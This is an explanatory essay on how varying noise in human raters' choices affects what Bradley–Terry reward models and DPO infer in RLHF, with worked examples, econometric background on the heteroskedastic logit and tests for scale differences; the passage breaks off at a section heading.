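# Varying noise in human choices: scale, preference and what reward models infer

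## How a reward model turns choices into values

A reward model is a program that gives each of a chatbot's answers a numerical score, meant to track how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, called a rater, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier picks, so any method for turning picks into scores has to account for this noise. In the usual formula, every rater is equally noisy on every comparison. Economists who study choices have long used models in which the noise varies. Whether reward models should do the same depends on what the noise is and how much anyone can learn about it from the choices themselves.

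### From one comparison to a probability

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of somebody panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Reply A starts with sympathy and suggests a single practice run. Reply B bluntly tells the person to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Suppose a hundred raters compare the two replies and 73 pick A.

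A random utility model accounts for such a split by giving every answer two parts. The systematic value r stays the same each time the answer comes up. The random term ε takes a new value at each comparison. The rater picks the answer with the larger sum, so A wins when

r(A) + ε(A) > r(B) + ε(B).

Equivalently, the person chooses A when the difference in noise, ε(B) − ε(A), is smaller than the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). To turn this condition into a probability, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the noise. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail, in which a draw falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−αx)). The positive number α, called the scale, is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*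 (2000). A high scale therefore means little noise. Many authors use the inverse, 1/α, and call it the temperature.

The reason for picking the Gumbel is mostly convenience. If the two noise terms are independent and share the same α, their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the choice probability comes out in one line:

P(A over B) = σ(α[r(A) − r(B)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

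Normal noise would give a curve of almost the same shape, but without such a simple formula. With α = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it in this way from standard Gumbel errors. Lambert instead starts by giving each item a positive strength p, so that A beats B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r turns this fraction into the logistic formula.

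The derivation needs the noise terms to be independent and identically distributed. Identically distributed noise has the same spread for every answer, rater and occasion.

### The training loss

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. For one comparison the quantity to minimise is

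loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1 and rises to 1.31 if it trails by 1. The gradient that widens the gap has size 1 − σ(gap), which is the probability the model currently gives to the rater choosing the other answer. The scores therefore change more when the model considered the rater's choice less likely.

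Of the hundred raters, the 73 who chose A pull the gap up and the 27 who chose B pull it down. The two effects balance when σ(gap) = 0.73, which happens at a gap of about 1. If 98 had chosen A, they would have balanced at a gap of about 4. The noise matters so much because no rater said how much better A was, so the rate of disagreement is this method's only evidence about strength of preference.

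Real data sets seldom have a hundred votes on one pair. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that chess has far more games than players, while RLHF has about as many answers as comparisons. A reward model can estimate the gap between two answers only by pooling comparisons that the network represents similarly, so its estimate reflects disagreement across that whole pool.

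### Choosing a zero and a unit

Comparisons leave two things about the scores undetermined. One is the zero point, because adding the same constant to both scores changes no probability. Since raters always compare answers to the same request, this constant can differ from request to request. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives a small example about replacing an engine. The recovered rewards are 0.76 below the true ones at low mileage and 0.10 above them at high mileage, although every preference probability is the same. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference option removes this ambiguity.

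Choice data also leave the unit of reward undetermined. In the choice formula, α appears only as a multiplier of the reward gap, so doubling every reward and halving α leaves each probability unchanged. A choice probability therefore reveals only the product α[r(A) − r(B)], the standardised gap. Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it under the model's assumptions. Here the product is identified, but its two factors are not. Setting α = 1 is a normalisation, which means the analyst picks an arbitrary value because the data cannot supply one.

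The table holds the reward gap at 1 and changes only the scale.

| Scale α | Temperature 1/α | Reward gap | Standardised gap | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 98% |

An analyst who assumes α = 1 will infer gaps of 0.25, 1 and 4 from these three percentages, although the true gap is the same in all three cases. A rater with a scale near zero chooses almost at random regardless of the answers, while one with a very large scale almost always chooses the better answer.

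Other normalisations are possible. Biogeme's *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, a worked example for a program that estimates choice models, fixes the weight on cost at −1 and estimates the scale. Utility is then measured in Swiss francs, and the remaining weights are willingness to pay. Course notes from the University of Notre Dame make the same point about ordinary logistic regression, which fixes the variance of the residual at 3.29 (the variance of a logistic variable with α = 1). A different normalisation would change the coefficients but not the predicted probabilities. A chatbot's answers have no price, so a reward model has no natural unit like the one a train fare provides.

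The scale describes something real, because people vary in how consistently they choose. But their choices don't show this consistency separately from how much they care. In *Note on the scale parameter*, Bierlaire warns students that a parameter can exist without being identified, and that this matters most when somebody applies the model in a specific setting.

### Three meanings of β

Papers on these subjects use the letter β for quantities that have little to do with each other.

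In work on how people choose, β often denotes the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably the chooser takes the better option. This is the scale, α. Even within this work, the meaning of β varies. Zeng and colleagues describe a chooser who weights each option by exp(r/β), so their β is a temperature, and a large β means a noisy chooser.

In the training of the chatbot itself, β is usually the penalty coefficient, for which λ is a safer symbol. Developers treat the chatbot as a policy π, a rule that gives every possible answer a probability. They look for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus λ times a measure of how far it has drifted from the reference model it started as (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The best policy under that objective is

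π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r(answer)/λ).

This has the same form as Zeng and colleagues' noisy chooser, which no doubt explains some of the confusion. But the developers choose λ, which doesn't describe any person, to keep the chatbot from drifting to strange answers where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

The two are easiest to confuse in direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It works by solving the formula above for the reward, which gives r = λ log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each request. Put that into the Bradley–Terry loss and the constant cancels, leaving

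loss = −log σ(λ[log(π/π_ref)(chosen) − log(π/π_ref)(rejected)]).

Here λ takes the place that α had in the choice formula. If the raters' true scale is α but the developer assumes it is 1, fitting this loss gives the same policy as optimizing the true rewards with a penalty of λ/α. A developer who tunes λ is therefore partly compensating for not having estimated α.

In econometrics, β is the list of utility weights, w. An option's value is a weighted sum of its features, r = w·x, where x might hold travel time and cost, or an answer's length and accuracy. Choices identify only the products αw, for the reason already given. Rawat, writing for economists, uses β for model parameters and λ for the penalty, and warns in a footnote that the RLHF literature uses different notation.

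### Where the formula came from

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a law of comparative judgement in 1927, and researchers first used such models to study how well people distinguish perceptual stimuli. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry introduced their model in a 1952 statistics paper on ranking by paired comparisons. R. Duncan Luce published a general theory of probabilistic choice in 1959. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden derived the logit, which extends the logistic formula to any number of options, from a theory of how a population of self-interested people chooses.

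In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden describes a test of this work on the BART railway in the San Francisco area before the line opened. The official forecast gave BART about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3 percent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. Similarly, a reward model can predict the totals of people's choices accurately even if the values it infers are wrong.

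Machine learning adopted the idea much later, in the form of the logit with one fixed temperature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to two groups who independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that comparisons could train agents without a hand-written reward, and the name RLHF came afterwards. According to Lambert, Bradley–Terry is still the most common kind of reward model.

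### What the random term can stand for

Thurstone and Luce treated choice as inherently random, so the same person facing the same options may choose differently. McFadden assumed that each person chooses deterministically, and that ε covers whatever the analyst has failed to observe about the person and the options. The two interpretations lead to the same formula but give r different meanings.

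The 27 raters who picked the blunt reply may have skimmed or clicked the wrong box. In that case A is better by everyone's standards, and a good method should discount the 27 votes as errors. The raters may instead have responded to something real that the reward model cannot represent, such as a phrase in A that some of them found patronising. Then ε is an omitted consideration, and a richer model would shrink it. Or the 27 may simply prefer bluntness and would pick B every time, in which case nobody has made a mistake and the gap of 1 summarises a vote. Rawat argues that when raters differ, pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference, only a score that depends on who was sampled and how the loss combines their choices.

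McFadden's original argument was about differing tastes, where a population has a tipping point at which people switch from one option to another. McFadden later acknowledged that people's perceptions also shift with context and are "sometimes volatile", particularly when the alternatives are unfamiliar. A rater comparing two long answers on a subject they have never studied seems to be in much the same position.

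On any of these readings, the noise is unlikely to be the same everywhere. It could vary with the item, since almost anyone can tell which of two replies names the right capital city, but most raters may have to guess between two plausible proofs of a theorem. It could also vary with the rater, since some are specialists and some are hurrying through a queue. And the same rater may be more consistent at the start of a shift than at the end, or with clear instructions than with vague ones.

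Sun writes down a version of the reward model that allows for part of this. Every answer to a request gets a second number, v, for how hard its value is to judge, and the reward gap is divided by a combination of the two:

P(A over B) = σ([r(A) − r(B)] / √((v(A)² + v(B)²)/2)).

In this notation, α is one over that square root, so pairs that are hard to judge have a low scale. Standard practice sets every v to 1, which gives the usual loss. Sun compares this to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker, and suggests learning v from the data instead, but does not test the idea. It is related to the heteroskedastic logit in econometrics, where the scale depends on observed features of the item, the rater or the setting. A separate difficulty is that choices alone may not be enough to determine v, because a small gap and a noisy judgement produce the same split.

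When all comparisons share one scale, setting α = 1 only fixes the unit. Otherwise, it makes an empirical assumption that may be false, for example that a tired novice judging two proofs is exactly as consistent as an expert checking a date.

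## What a single temperature does when the noise varies

How much harm the fixed scale does, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also describes as standard, depends on what the noise varies with. At best, the fitted rewards are wrong only by a common factor. At worst, the reward model ranks two answers in the opposite order from the raters' own values. To compare the cases, suppose that data are unlimited, that the developer fits the scores with α = 1, and that all raters share the same true rewards. (People whose rewards themselves differ are a separate problem.)

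### The same noise everywhere

If the true scale is 0.5 on every comparison, the fit recovers the standardised gaps, so every reward gap comes out at half its true size. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) illustrates the effect on the labels with a pair that people label correctly 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 but only 75% of the time at a temperature of 2.

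Halving every gap doesn't change the rankings. It doesn't change the trade-offs either, because the ratios between the utility weights stay the same. It does weaken the reward relative to the penalty coefficient λ, but tuning λ makes up for that.

### Noise that varies with the prompt

Some prompts are harder to judge than others, for instance because the task is vague. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses a choice model in which each prompt has its own noise level. Choices still reveal only the standardised gaps, so a reward model that can set the gaps on each prompt separately will learn the true rewards multiplied by that prompt's scale.

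Since the scale is positive, the best answer to each prompt still gets the highest score. A system that generates sixteen answers and shows the user the top-scoring one would pick the same answer as before.

However, the gaps shrink on the noisy prompts. Suppose two prompts each have a good answer whose true reward is 2 higher than a poor one's. If the scale is 1 on the clear prompt and 0.25 on the noisy one, the fitted gaps are 2 and 0.5. Suppose also that the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer and that λ is 1. After training, it gives the good answer 88% of the time on the clear prompt but only 62% of the time on the noisy one. Training on the true rewards would give 88% on both, so shrinking the gap has the same effect as making the penalty four times as strong on the noisy prompt.

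Whether this is a fault depends on where the noise comes from. If the request was so vague that nobody could say what a good answer would be, some caution is reasonable. But if the raters were guessing because the proofs were long, the chatbot gets less training pressure to produce the correct proof, even though the difference in quality between it and the flawed one is just as large.

### Noise that varies with the rater

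Suppose that some raters are more careful than others and that each rater receives prompts at random. The share of votes for the better answer is then the average of σ(α × gap) over the raters. Each rater's curve starts at 50% and rises with the gap, so the better answer still wins a majority in every pair, and a wider gap still brings a larger majority. But the average of several logistic curves is flatter than a logistic curve. The table shows this for a pool in which half the raters have a scale of 4 and half have a scale of 0.25.

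| True gap | Careful raters (α = 4) | Noisy raters (α = 0.25) | All raters | Gap inferred with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% | 52% | 62% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 98% | 56% | 77% | 1.22 |
| 4 | 100% | 73% | 87% | 1.86 |

The largest true gap is sixteen times the smallest, but the largest inferred gap is less than four times the smallest. Once the careful raters agree almost unanimously, further improvement can change only the noisy raters' choices, and it changes those only slightly. The reward model therefore undervalues large improvements relative to small ones.

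In an extreme version, a rater sometimes clicks at random. Christiano and colleagues (2017) assumed that this happens 10% of the time, as Kaufmann and colleagues note. Under that assumption, even an overwhelmingly better answer gets at most 95% of the votes.

Differences between raters could well be large. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 users with scales from 0.1 to 10. Together with other sources of error, this range produced error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, compared with 12% to 37% in an earlier study of human feedback.

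The claim that the order survives also needs a qualification. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a Bradley–Terry score implicitly compares an answer with the other answers in the training data, so the fitted reward depends on those answers. If both answers in every comparison come from the same source, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against that source. A truly better answer has a higher win rate, so the scores put the answers in the right order.

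When answers are matched unevenly, the fit can rank them in the wrong order. With the same raters, suppose answer B is 1 better than C, which is 1 better than D. Answer A is 3 better than D, but raters have compared it only with D. The fit puts B ahead of D by 1.22 + 1.22 = 2.44, but it puts A ahead of D by only 1.66 because the choice curve is so flat at large gaps. B therefore scores higher than A, although A is better.

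### Noise that follows what the answers differ in

A single temperature does the most harm when raters are noisier about one quality of an answer than another. Suppose people value accuracy at 2 per unit and warmth at 1 per unit. In the training data, answers differ in accuracy only on technical prompts, where judging is hard and the scale is 0.25. They differ in warmth only in casual chat, where the scale is 1. In each comparison, one answer is better by one unit.

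| Prompts | What differs | True weight | Scale | Raters picking the better answer | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Accuracy | 2 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.5 |
| Casual chat | Warmth | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 |

The fitted weights are the true weights multiplied by the scales. The raters would give up two units of warmth for one unit of accuracy, but in the reward model one unit of accuracy is worth only half a unit of warmth.

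Suppose somebody casually asks the chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answer is one unit more accurate, and the other is one unit warmer. The accurate answer is better by 1 under the raters' own values, but the warm answer scores 0.5 higher under the fitted reward. A chatbot that starts out equally likely to give either answer and trains on the fitted reward with λ = 1 will give the warm answer 62% of the time. If it had trained on the true rewards, it would have given the accurate answer 73% of the time.

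Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not correct the error, because the fitted weights would only converge more closely on 0.5 and 1. Testing the reward model on comparisons left out of training, the usual check, would not reveal it, because the model's predictions of 62% on technical prompts and 73% in chat are both exactly right. The error appears only when a choice sets accuracy against warmth, and the training data contain no such choice.

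A more flexible reward model does not solve this either. It could learn a separate weight for accuracy on technical prompts, but it would still have to extrapolate to the question about medicines from comparisons made elsewhere. Reward models are useful because they extrapolate in this way, and in doing so they can carry a difference in noise over as if it were a difference in value. (Something similar can happen within one prompt if the noise differs between pairs of responses.)

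The bias reverses the weights here because the scales differ by a factor of four and the true weights only by a factor of two. A smaller difference in scale might not reverse them. With a scale of 0.5 on technical prompts, the two fitted weights would be equal. With 0.75, the fitted weight on accuracy would be one and a half times the weight on warmth, instead of twice.

### What econometricians already knew

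Heteroskedasticity is noise whose spread varies from one observation to the next. *Specification Error in Probit Models* (Yatchew and Griliches, 1985) is the standard reference on what it does to models of yes-or-no choices. *Difficult Choices* (Keele and Park, 2006) cites that paper for the result that ignoring heteroskedasticity makes the estimated weights of a logit or probit (a logit with normal noise) biased and inconsistent. An inconsistent estimate settles on the wrong value however much data there is.

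Ordinary linear regression does not have this problem. Uneven noise makes its standard errors wrong, but the estimated weights are still right on average. In a regression on house prices, for example, the analyst observes the prices themselves, and so can estimate both the average price and how widely prices scatter around it. A choice shows only which option had the higher utility, so choice data can identify only the product of weight and scale. If the analyst assumes the spread of the noise is constant when it isn't, the variation changes the estimated weights.

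Many analysts respond to uneven noise with robust standard errors, which are margins of error that remain valid when the noise does not have the assumed spread. This works well in a linear regression, but Stata's *Two faces of misspecification in maximum likelihood* shows by simulation that it fails in a probit. The simulation drew 2,000 samples of 10,000 observations each, with noise that depended on the same variables as the choice. One variable had a true average effect of −0.210 on the probability of a "yes". A probit that modelled the noise estimated −0.210, while an ordinary probit estimated −0.099. Even with robust standard errors, the ordinary probit's test rejected the true value in every sample, when it should have rejected it in only 5%. The robust standard errors accurately measured the spread of the ordinary probit's estimates, but those estimates were converging to the wrong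 value.

In the same simulation, the ordinary probit estimated the effects of a categorical variable almost correctly, for example −0.193 against a true value of −0.190. So a fixed-scale model can get some effects right and others badly wrong, and the analyst cannot tell from the output which are which.

All of this is now textbook material. Sarrias (2023) opens *Estimating Heteroskedastic and Instrumental Variable Models for Binary Outcome Variables in R* by giving the inconsistency result as a reason for writing new software, and Giles (2015) calls testing for equal variance "especially important" in logit and probit models.

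### Guessing the scale too high or too low

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022; published 2023) is an early machine learning study of the harm a wrong scale does. It used small simulated worlds, not language models, in which a learner tried to infer what a person wanted from demonstrations (the person steers), comparisons (the person picks the better of two routes) or emergency stops (the person halts a robot partway along its route). Some of these are easier to give than others, so there is no reason to expect the same noise in all of them. Earlier work had mostly set the scale to 1 or another convenient constant.

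To calibrate the scale, the experimenter tells the person what to value, and the person gives feedback as if those values were their own. Since the reward is known, the scale is the only unknown in the choice formula, and the learner picks the scale that makes the person's choices most probable. Each calibration used four randomly chosen reward functions, with five pieces of feedback on each. The learner then received five more pieces of feedback about a reward it did not know, and inferred that reward using the fitted scale.

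The world was a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. A reward function gave each colour a value. Regret measured the share of the achievable improvement over random behaviour that was lost by acting on the inferred reward.

Overestimating how consistently simulated people chose raised regret more than underestimating it. When they were very noisy, the fitted scale gave much lower regret than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true scale. When they were more consistent than the default assumed, the default raised regret only slightly, although it made the inferred reward values less accurate.

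This is consistent with the claim that a common error in the scale only rescales the rewards, because Ghosal and colleagues gave all their candidate reward functions the same overall size. The learner therefore could not compensate for a wrong scale by making the rewards larger or smaller. Instead, the scale determined how much the learner trusted each of a handful of observations.

Three propositions in the paper are meant to explain the asymmetry, and the most useful one is about mistakes. Suppose a person picks an option worth d less than the best one, and the learner assumes a scale of α̂. The learner then gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−α̂d) under the true reward, because the formula divides exp(α̂ × the chosen option's reward) by a sum that includes exp(α̂ × the best option's reward). With two options and d = 1, the mistake has a probability of 27% if α̂ is 1, but under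 2% if α̂ is 4. A learner that assumes 4 therefore treats an ordinary mistake as strong evidence against the true reward.

According to another proposition, the learner becomes more confident as α̂ rises, and the proof covers the two extremes. At zero, the learner gets no information from feedback and keeps its starting beliefs. As α̂ grows without limit, the learner rules out every reward function under which the person's choice was not the best available.

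The remaining proposition is too strong. According to it, if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever scale the learner assumes. Suppose the chosen option beats the alternative by 1 under the true reward and by 2 under a rival reward function. With α̂ = 1, the choice has a probability of 73% under the true reward and 88% under the rival, so the rival fits better. The mistake in the printed proof is to confuse the best option under a given reward with the reward that best explains a given option.

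A weaker claim holds and is enough for the argument. Under the true reward, a correct choice among n options has a probability of at least 1/n, so observing one can shift the odds against the true reward by at most a factor of n, whatever the assumed scale α̂. But a mistake can shift them by a factor that grows exponentially with α̂.

Real people's choices are biased as well as noisy. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who fixed on the most intense moment of an experience, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic. With demonstrations, fitting the scale helped with short-sightedness and the focus on intense moments, but not with optimism. For a simulated person who was short-sighted and also fixed on intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default scale, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. Under some extreme biases,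 nearly all reward functions explained the behaviour equally well, so no choice of scale could recover the right one.

The scale also mattered when the learner could choose what kind of feedback to ask for. If people were equally noisy in every kind of feedback, the learner learned most from demonstrations at high scales and from comparisons at low ones. A very noisy demonstrator can do many uninformative things, while a comparison limits the person to two options that the learner chose because they were informative. In one test, the true scale was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. The default of 1 was therefore ten times too high for demonstrations and ten times too low for comparisons, and most of the harm came from asking for the wrong kind of feedback.

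In the user study, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. The researchers fitted the scale on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. Fitting the scale helped with demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly anyway. It helped especially when the learner chose between the two kinds of feedback.

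An experiment in which seven people moved around a coloured grid is weak evidence about chatbot raters. The calibration also depends on people being able to adopt somebody else's values on request, which is easier to imagine for "red tiles are worth 0.6" than for what makes a good reply to a frightened person. Ghosal and colleagues say that how to estimate the scale in practice remains an open question.

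### Later tests of a mis-set temperature

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same asymmetry with a different learning method. The experiment simulated experts at four scales, from nearly random to nearly optimal, and tested every combination of true and assumed scale over 30 random seeds. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a noisier expert than the real one. Overall, slightly underestimating the scale seemed safer than overestimating it. This experiment also used gridworlds, so the result supports the pattern but doesn't show that it extends to language models.

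Small errors in the assumed temperature may not matter much. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose method uses comparisons to repair a faulty hand-written reward, raised the temperature of their simulated labels but kept it at 1 in the fitting formula. The results were unaffected when the labels' temperature was 1.1 and worse when it was 2. But doubling the temperature also makes each label less informative, so the test does not show how much of the decline came from the wrong assumption.

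*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports less harm from errors in the teachers' scales. Its method chooses which conversations to ask about and which teachers to ask. The simulation added random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3 to the teachers' true scales, and performance stayed stable. But these errors affected only the choice of conversations and teachers, so the result is only weak evidence about what happens when the learner misinterprets the answers.

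Using the wrong kind of choice model can do more harm than assuming the wrong amount of noise. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that wrongly assuming choices were noisy but unbiased did far more harm than the biases did when the learner knew about them. In their example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes ordinary noise concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

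Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked in general how far an error in the model of the person can carry over into the inferred reward. Their worst case is bad: for any data set with continuous actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is almost exactly as assumed but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. That construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the observed actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, they prove a reassuring bound:

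expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person.

The error in the model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the reward parameters move away from their best value. A more accurate model of the person therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward.

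The guarantee is weakest when the noise is greatest. In a logit, the curvature that c measures contains a factor of α², so a low scale tends to make c small and the bound loose. Treating a scale of 0.25 as 1 is also a large error. On the technical prompts in the example above, the assumed model predicts that 88% of raters will pick the more accurate answer, but only 62% do.

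## The heteroskedastic logit: making the scale a function of what is observed

If raters are noisier on technical prompts than in casual chat, a developer can try to estimate how much noisier they are and correct the rewards for it. The heteroskedastic logit does this by replacing the fixed scale with a function of things the developer has recorded about each comparison:

P(A over B) = σ(exp(γ·z)[r(A) − r(B)]).

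The list z describes the item, the rater or the setting. It might hold a 1 if the prompt is technical and a 0 if not, the combined length of the two answers, and the number of hours the rater has worked that day. The list γ holds one coefficient for each feature, and the developer estimates these coefficients together with the rewards. The scale α is the exponential of γ·z, where γ·z is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. Health economists use the same form, for instance in *Preference heterogeneity in health valuation*, which analyses how people in Peru value different states of health.

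The exponential keeps the scale positive even when γ·z is negative. It also makes the effects of different features multiply. A coefficient of −0.7 on a yes-or-no feature multiplies the scale by exp(−0.7), or about half. If 73% of raters would otherwise pick the better answer, only 62% do when the feature is present. Two such features together cut the scale to about a quarter. If every coefficient in γ is zero, the model is the ordinary logit.

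The list z does not include a constant, though regressions usually do. A constant would multiply every scale by the same factor, which only changes the unit of reward. Without one, the scale is exactly 1 on any comparison whose features are all zero, and every other scale is relative to this baseline.

### What the data must contain

In the earlier example about the two medicines, answers differed in accuracy only on technical prompts and in warmth only in chat. Adding a scale coefficient for technical prompts would not have helped, because every value of the coefficient fits those data equally well. Accuracy might have a weight of 0.5 with a scale of 1 (no extra noise), or a weight of 2 with a scale of 0.25.

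Telling these apart requires a quality that varies in both settings. Suppose the answers also differ in clarity, which is worth 1 per unit everywhere. In chat, 73% of raters pick the clearer answer, which corresponds to a standardised gap of 1. On technical prompts only 56% do, which corresponds to 0.25. The scale on technical prompts is therefore a quarter of the scale in chat, and dividing the fitted weight on accuracy, 0.5, by 0.25 gives the correct value of 2.

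But this works only if people value clarity equally in both settings. If they care less about clarity in a technical answer, the model will attribute the difference to noise and overstate the value of accuracy. The heteroskedastic logit always assumes that the features in z change how consistently people choose but not what they value. When several qualities vary in both settings, the developer can at least check whether their effects all shrink by the same proportion.

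### Fitting the weights and the scale together

Let u stand for the standardised gap, exp(γ·z)[r(A) − r(B)], and let y be 1 if the rater picked A and 0 if they picked B. The loss is the same as for an ordinary reward model, with u in place of the reward gap, and its derivative with respect to u is σ(u) − y. If the reward is a weighted sum, r = w·x, and Δx is the difference between the features of A and those of B, the chain rule gives

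gradient for w = [σ(u) − y] × exp(γ·z) × Δx

gradient for γ = [σ(u) − y] × u × z.

The gradient for w is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the scale, so choices made under noisy conditions move the weights less. When gaps are small, halving the scale cuts the information a comparison gives about the weights to about a quarter. If hurrying halved a rater's scale, it would take about four hurried votes to provide as much information as one unhurried vote.

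The gradient for γ raises the coefficients of whatever features are present when a rater votes for the answer with the higher current reward, and lowers them when the rater votes against it. If the model predicts that 73% of raters will pick A but only 62% do, the net effect is to lower the estimated scale. When the model scores the two answers equally, u is zero and the vote has no effect on γ, because a choice between equally good answers doesn't show how consistent the rater is.

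Fitting an ordinary logit is easy because its loss is convex, which means it has the shape of a bowl and any downhill path leads to the bottom. The heteroskedastic logit keeps some of this. With γ held fixed, the scales are known numbers, and finding w is an ordinary logistic regression on rescaled features. With w held fixed, finding γ is also a convex problem if the scale is a linear function of γ. With the exponential it may not be. When a rater picks the answer with the higher score, the curvature of the loss in γ·z is

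u(1 − σ(u))(uσ(u) − 1),

which is negative for any u between 0 and about 1.28. This matters less than it might seem to. Votes for the lower-scoring answer always curve the loss upward, and near the true values the average curvature is u²σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is never negative.

The loss is not jointly convex in w and γ, even with a linear scale, because the two multiply each other. Suppose 73% of hurried raters pick A. A scale of 0.25 with a reward gap of 4 fits this perfectly, and so does a scale of 4 with a gap of 0.25. If the loss were convex, the point halfway between these two fits would also fit perfectly. But at that point the scale and the gap are both 2.125, which predicts that 99% will pick A. Other comparisons may determine which of the two fits is right, but an optimizer with a bad starting point could still get stuck. A sensible precaution is to start from the ordinary logit,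 with every γ at zero, and to repeat the fit from a few other starting points.

### Testing whether two groups differ only in noise

Transport and marketing researchers came up with the idea of comparing scales. They had survey answers about what people would choose and records of what they did choose, and wanted to know whether both reflected the same preferences. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, credit Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990) and Swait and Louviere (1993) with the key point that an analyst with two sources of choices can take one as the reference and estimate the ratio of their scales.

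A logit fitted separately to each source recovers that source's scale times its preference weights. If two sources have the same weights w but different noise, their coefficients are α₁w and α₂w, which are proportional. Plotting the second set against the first gives points near a straight line through the origin with slope α₂/α₁.

Swait and Louviere's 1993 paper in the Journal of Marketing Research turned this into a test. The analyst fits three versions of a model with K features to two data sets. In the separate version, each data set has its own weights (2K parameters). In the proportional version, the data sets share weights, but the second has its own scale (K + 1 parameters). In the identical version, they share both the weights and the scale (K parameters).

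1. Compare the separate version with the proportional one. Twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom if the weights are equal up to scale. If the statistic is too large, the preferences differ, and the test stops there.
2. Otherwise, compare the proportional version with the identical one, using one degree of freedom. If this statistic is too large, the groups share their preferences but differ in noise.

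The order matters because an analyst who directly compared the separate version with the identical one would reject equality whenever the noise differed, and might report a difference in taste that does not exist. And if the weights aren't proportional, no single number describes how much noisier one group is than the other.

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulate two groups of 5,000 people choosing among three options described by four features. Models fitted separately to each group had log-likelihoods of −5,441.26 and −5,487.79, for a total of −10,929.05. The proportional model, which gives the groups the same preferences but different scales, fit almost as well, with a test statistic of 0.02 against a threshold of 7.81. The identical model, which also gives them the same scale, had a log-likelihood of −10,941.14. Compared with the proportional model, its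 test statistic was 24.2 against a threshold of 3.84. The results therefore support equal preferences and unequal noise, with group B's scale about a third of group A's.

That conclusion is wrong, because Davis and colleagues built the data so that group A cared about all four features and group B cared about only two. If B had shared A's preferences, its coefficients on the other two features would have been about 0.03 in absolute value, too small to distinguish from zero even with 5,000 people's choices. When one group is very noisy, failing to reject equal preferences is therefore weak evidence that the preferences are equal, yet this is also when an analyst most wants to use the test. I expect the problem to be worse for a reward model with thousands of weights, where a real disagreement about a few of them could easily go unnoticed.

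Applied researchers have rarely used such methods. *Accounting for Scale Heterogeneity in Healthcare-Related Discrete Choice Experiments* (Wright, Vass, Sim and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 626 health studies published between 1990 and early 2016. Of the 278 that compared groups' preferences, 49 discussed scale and 18 used a formal method to account for differences in scale between groups. Among the studies that tested for such differences, 65% found them.

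### Choosing the baseline

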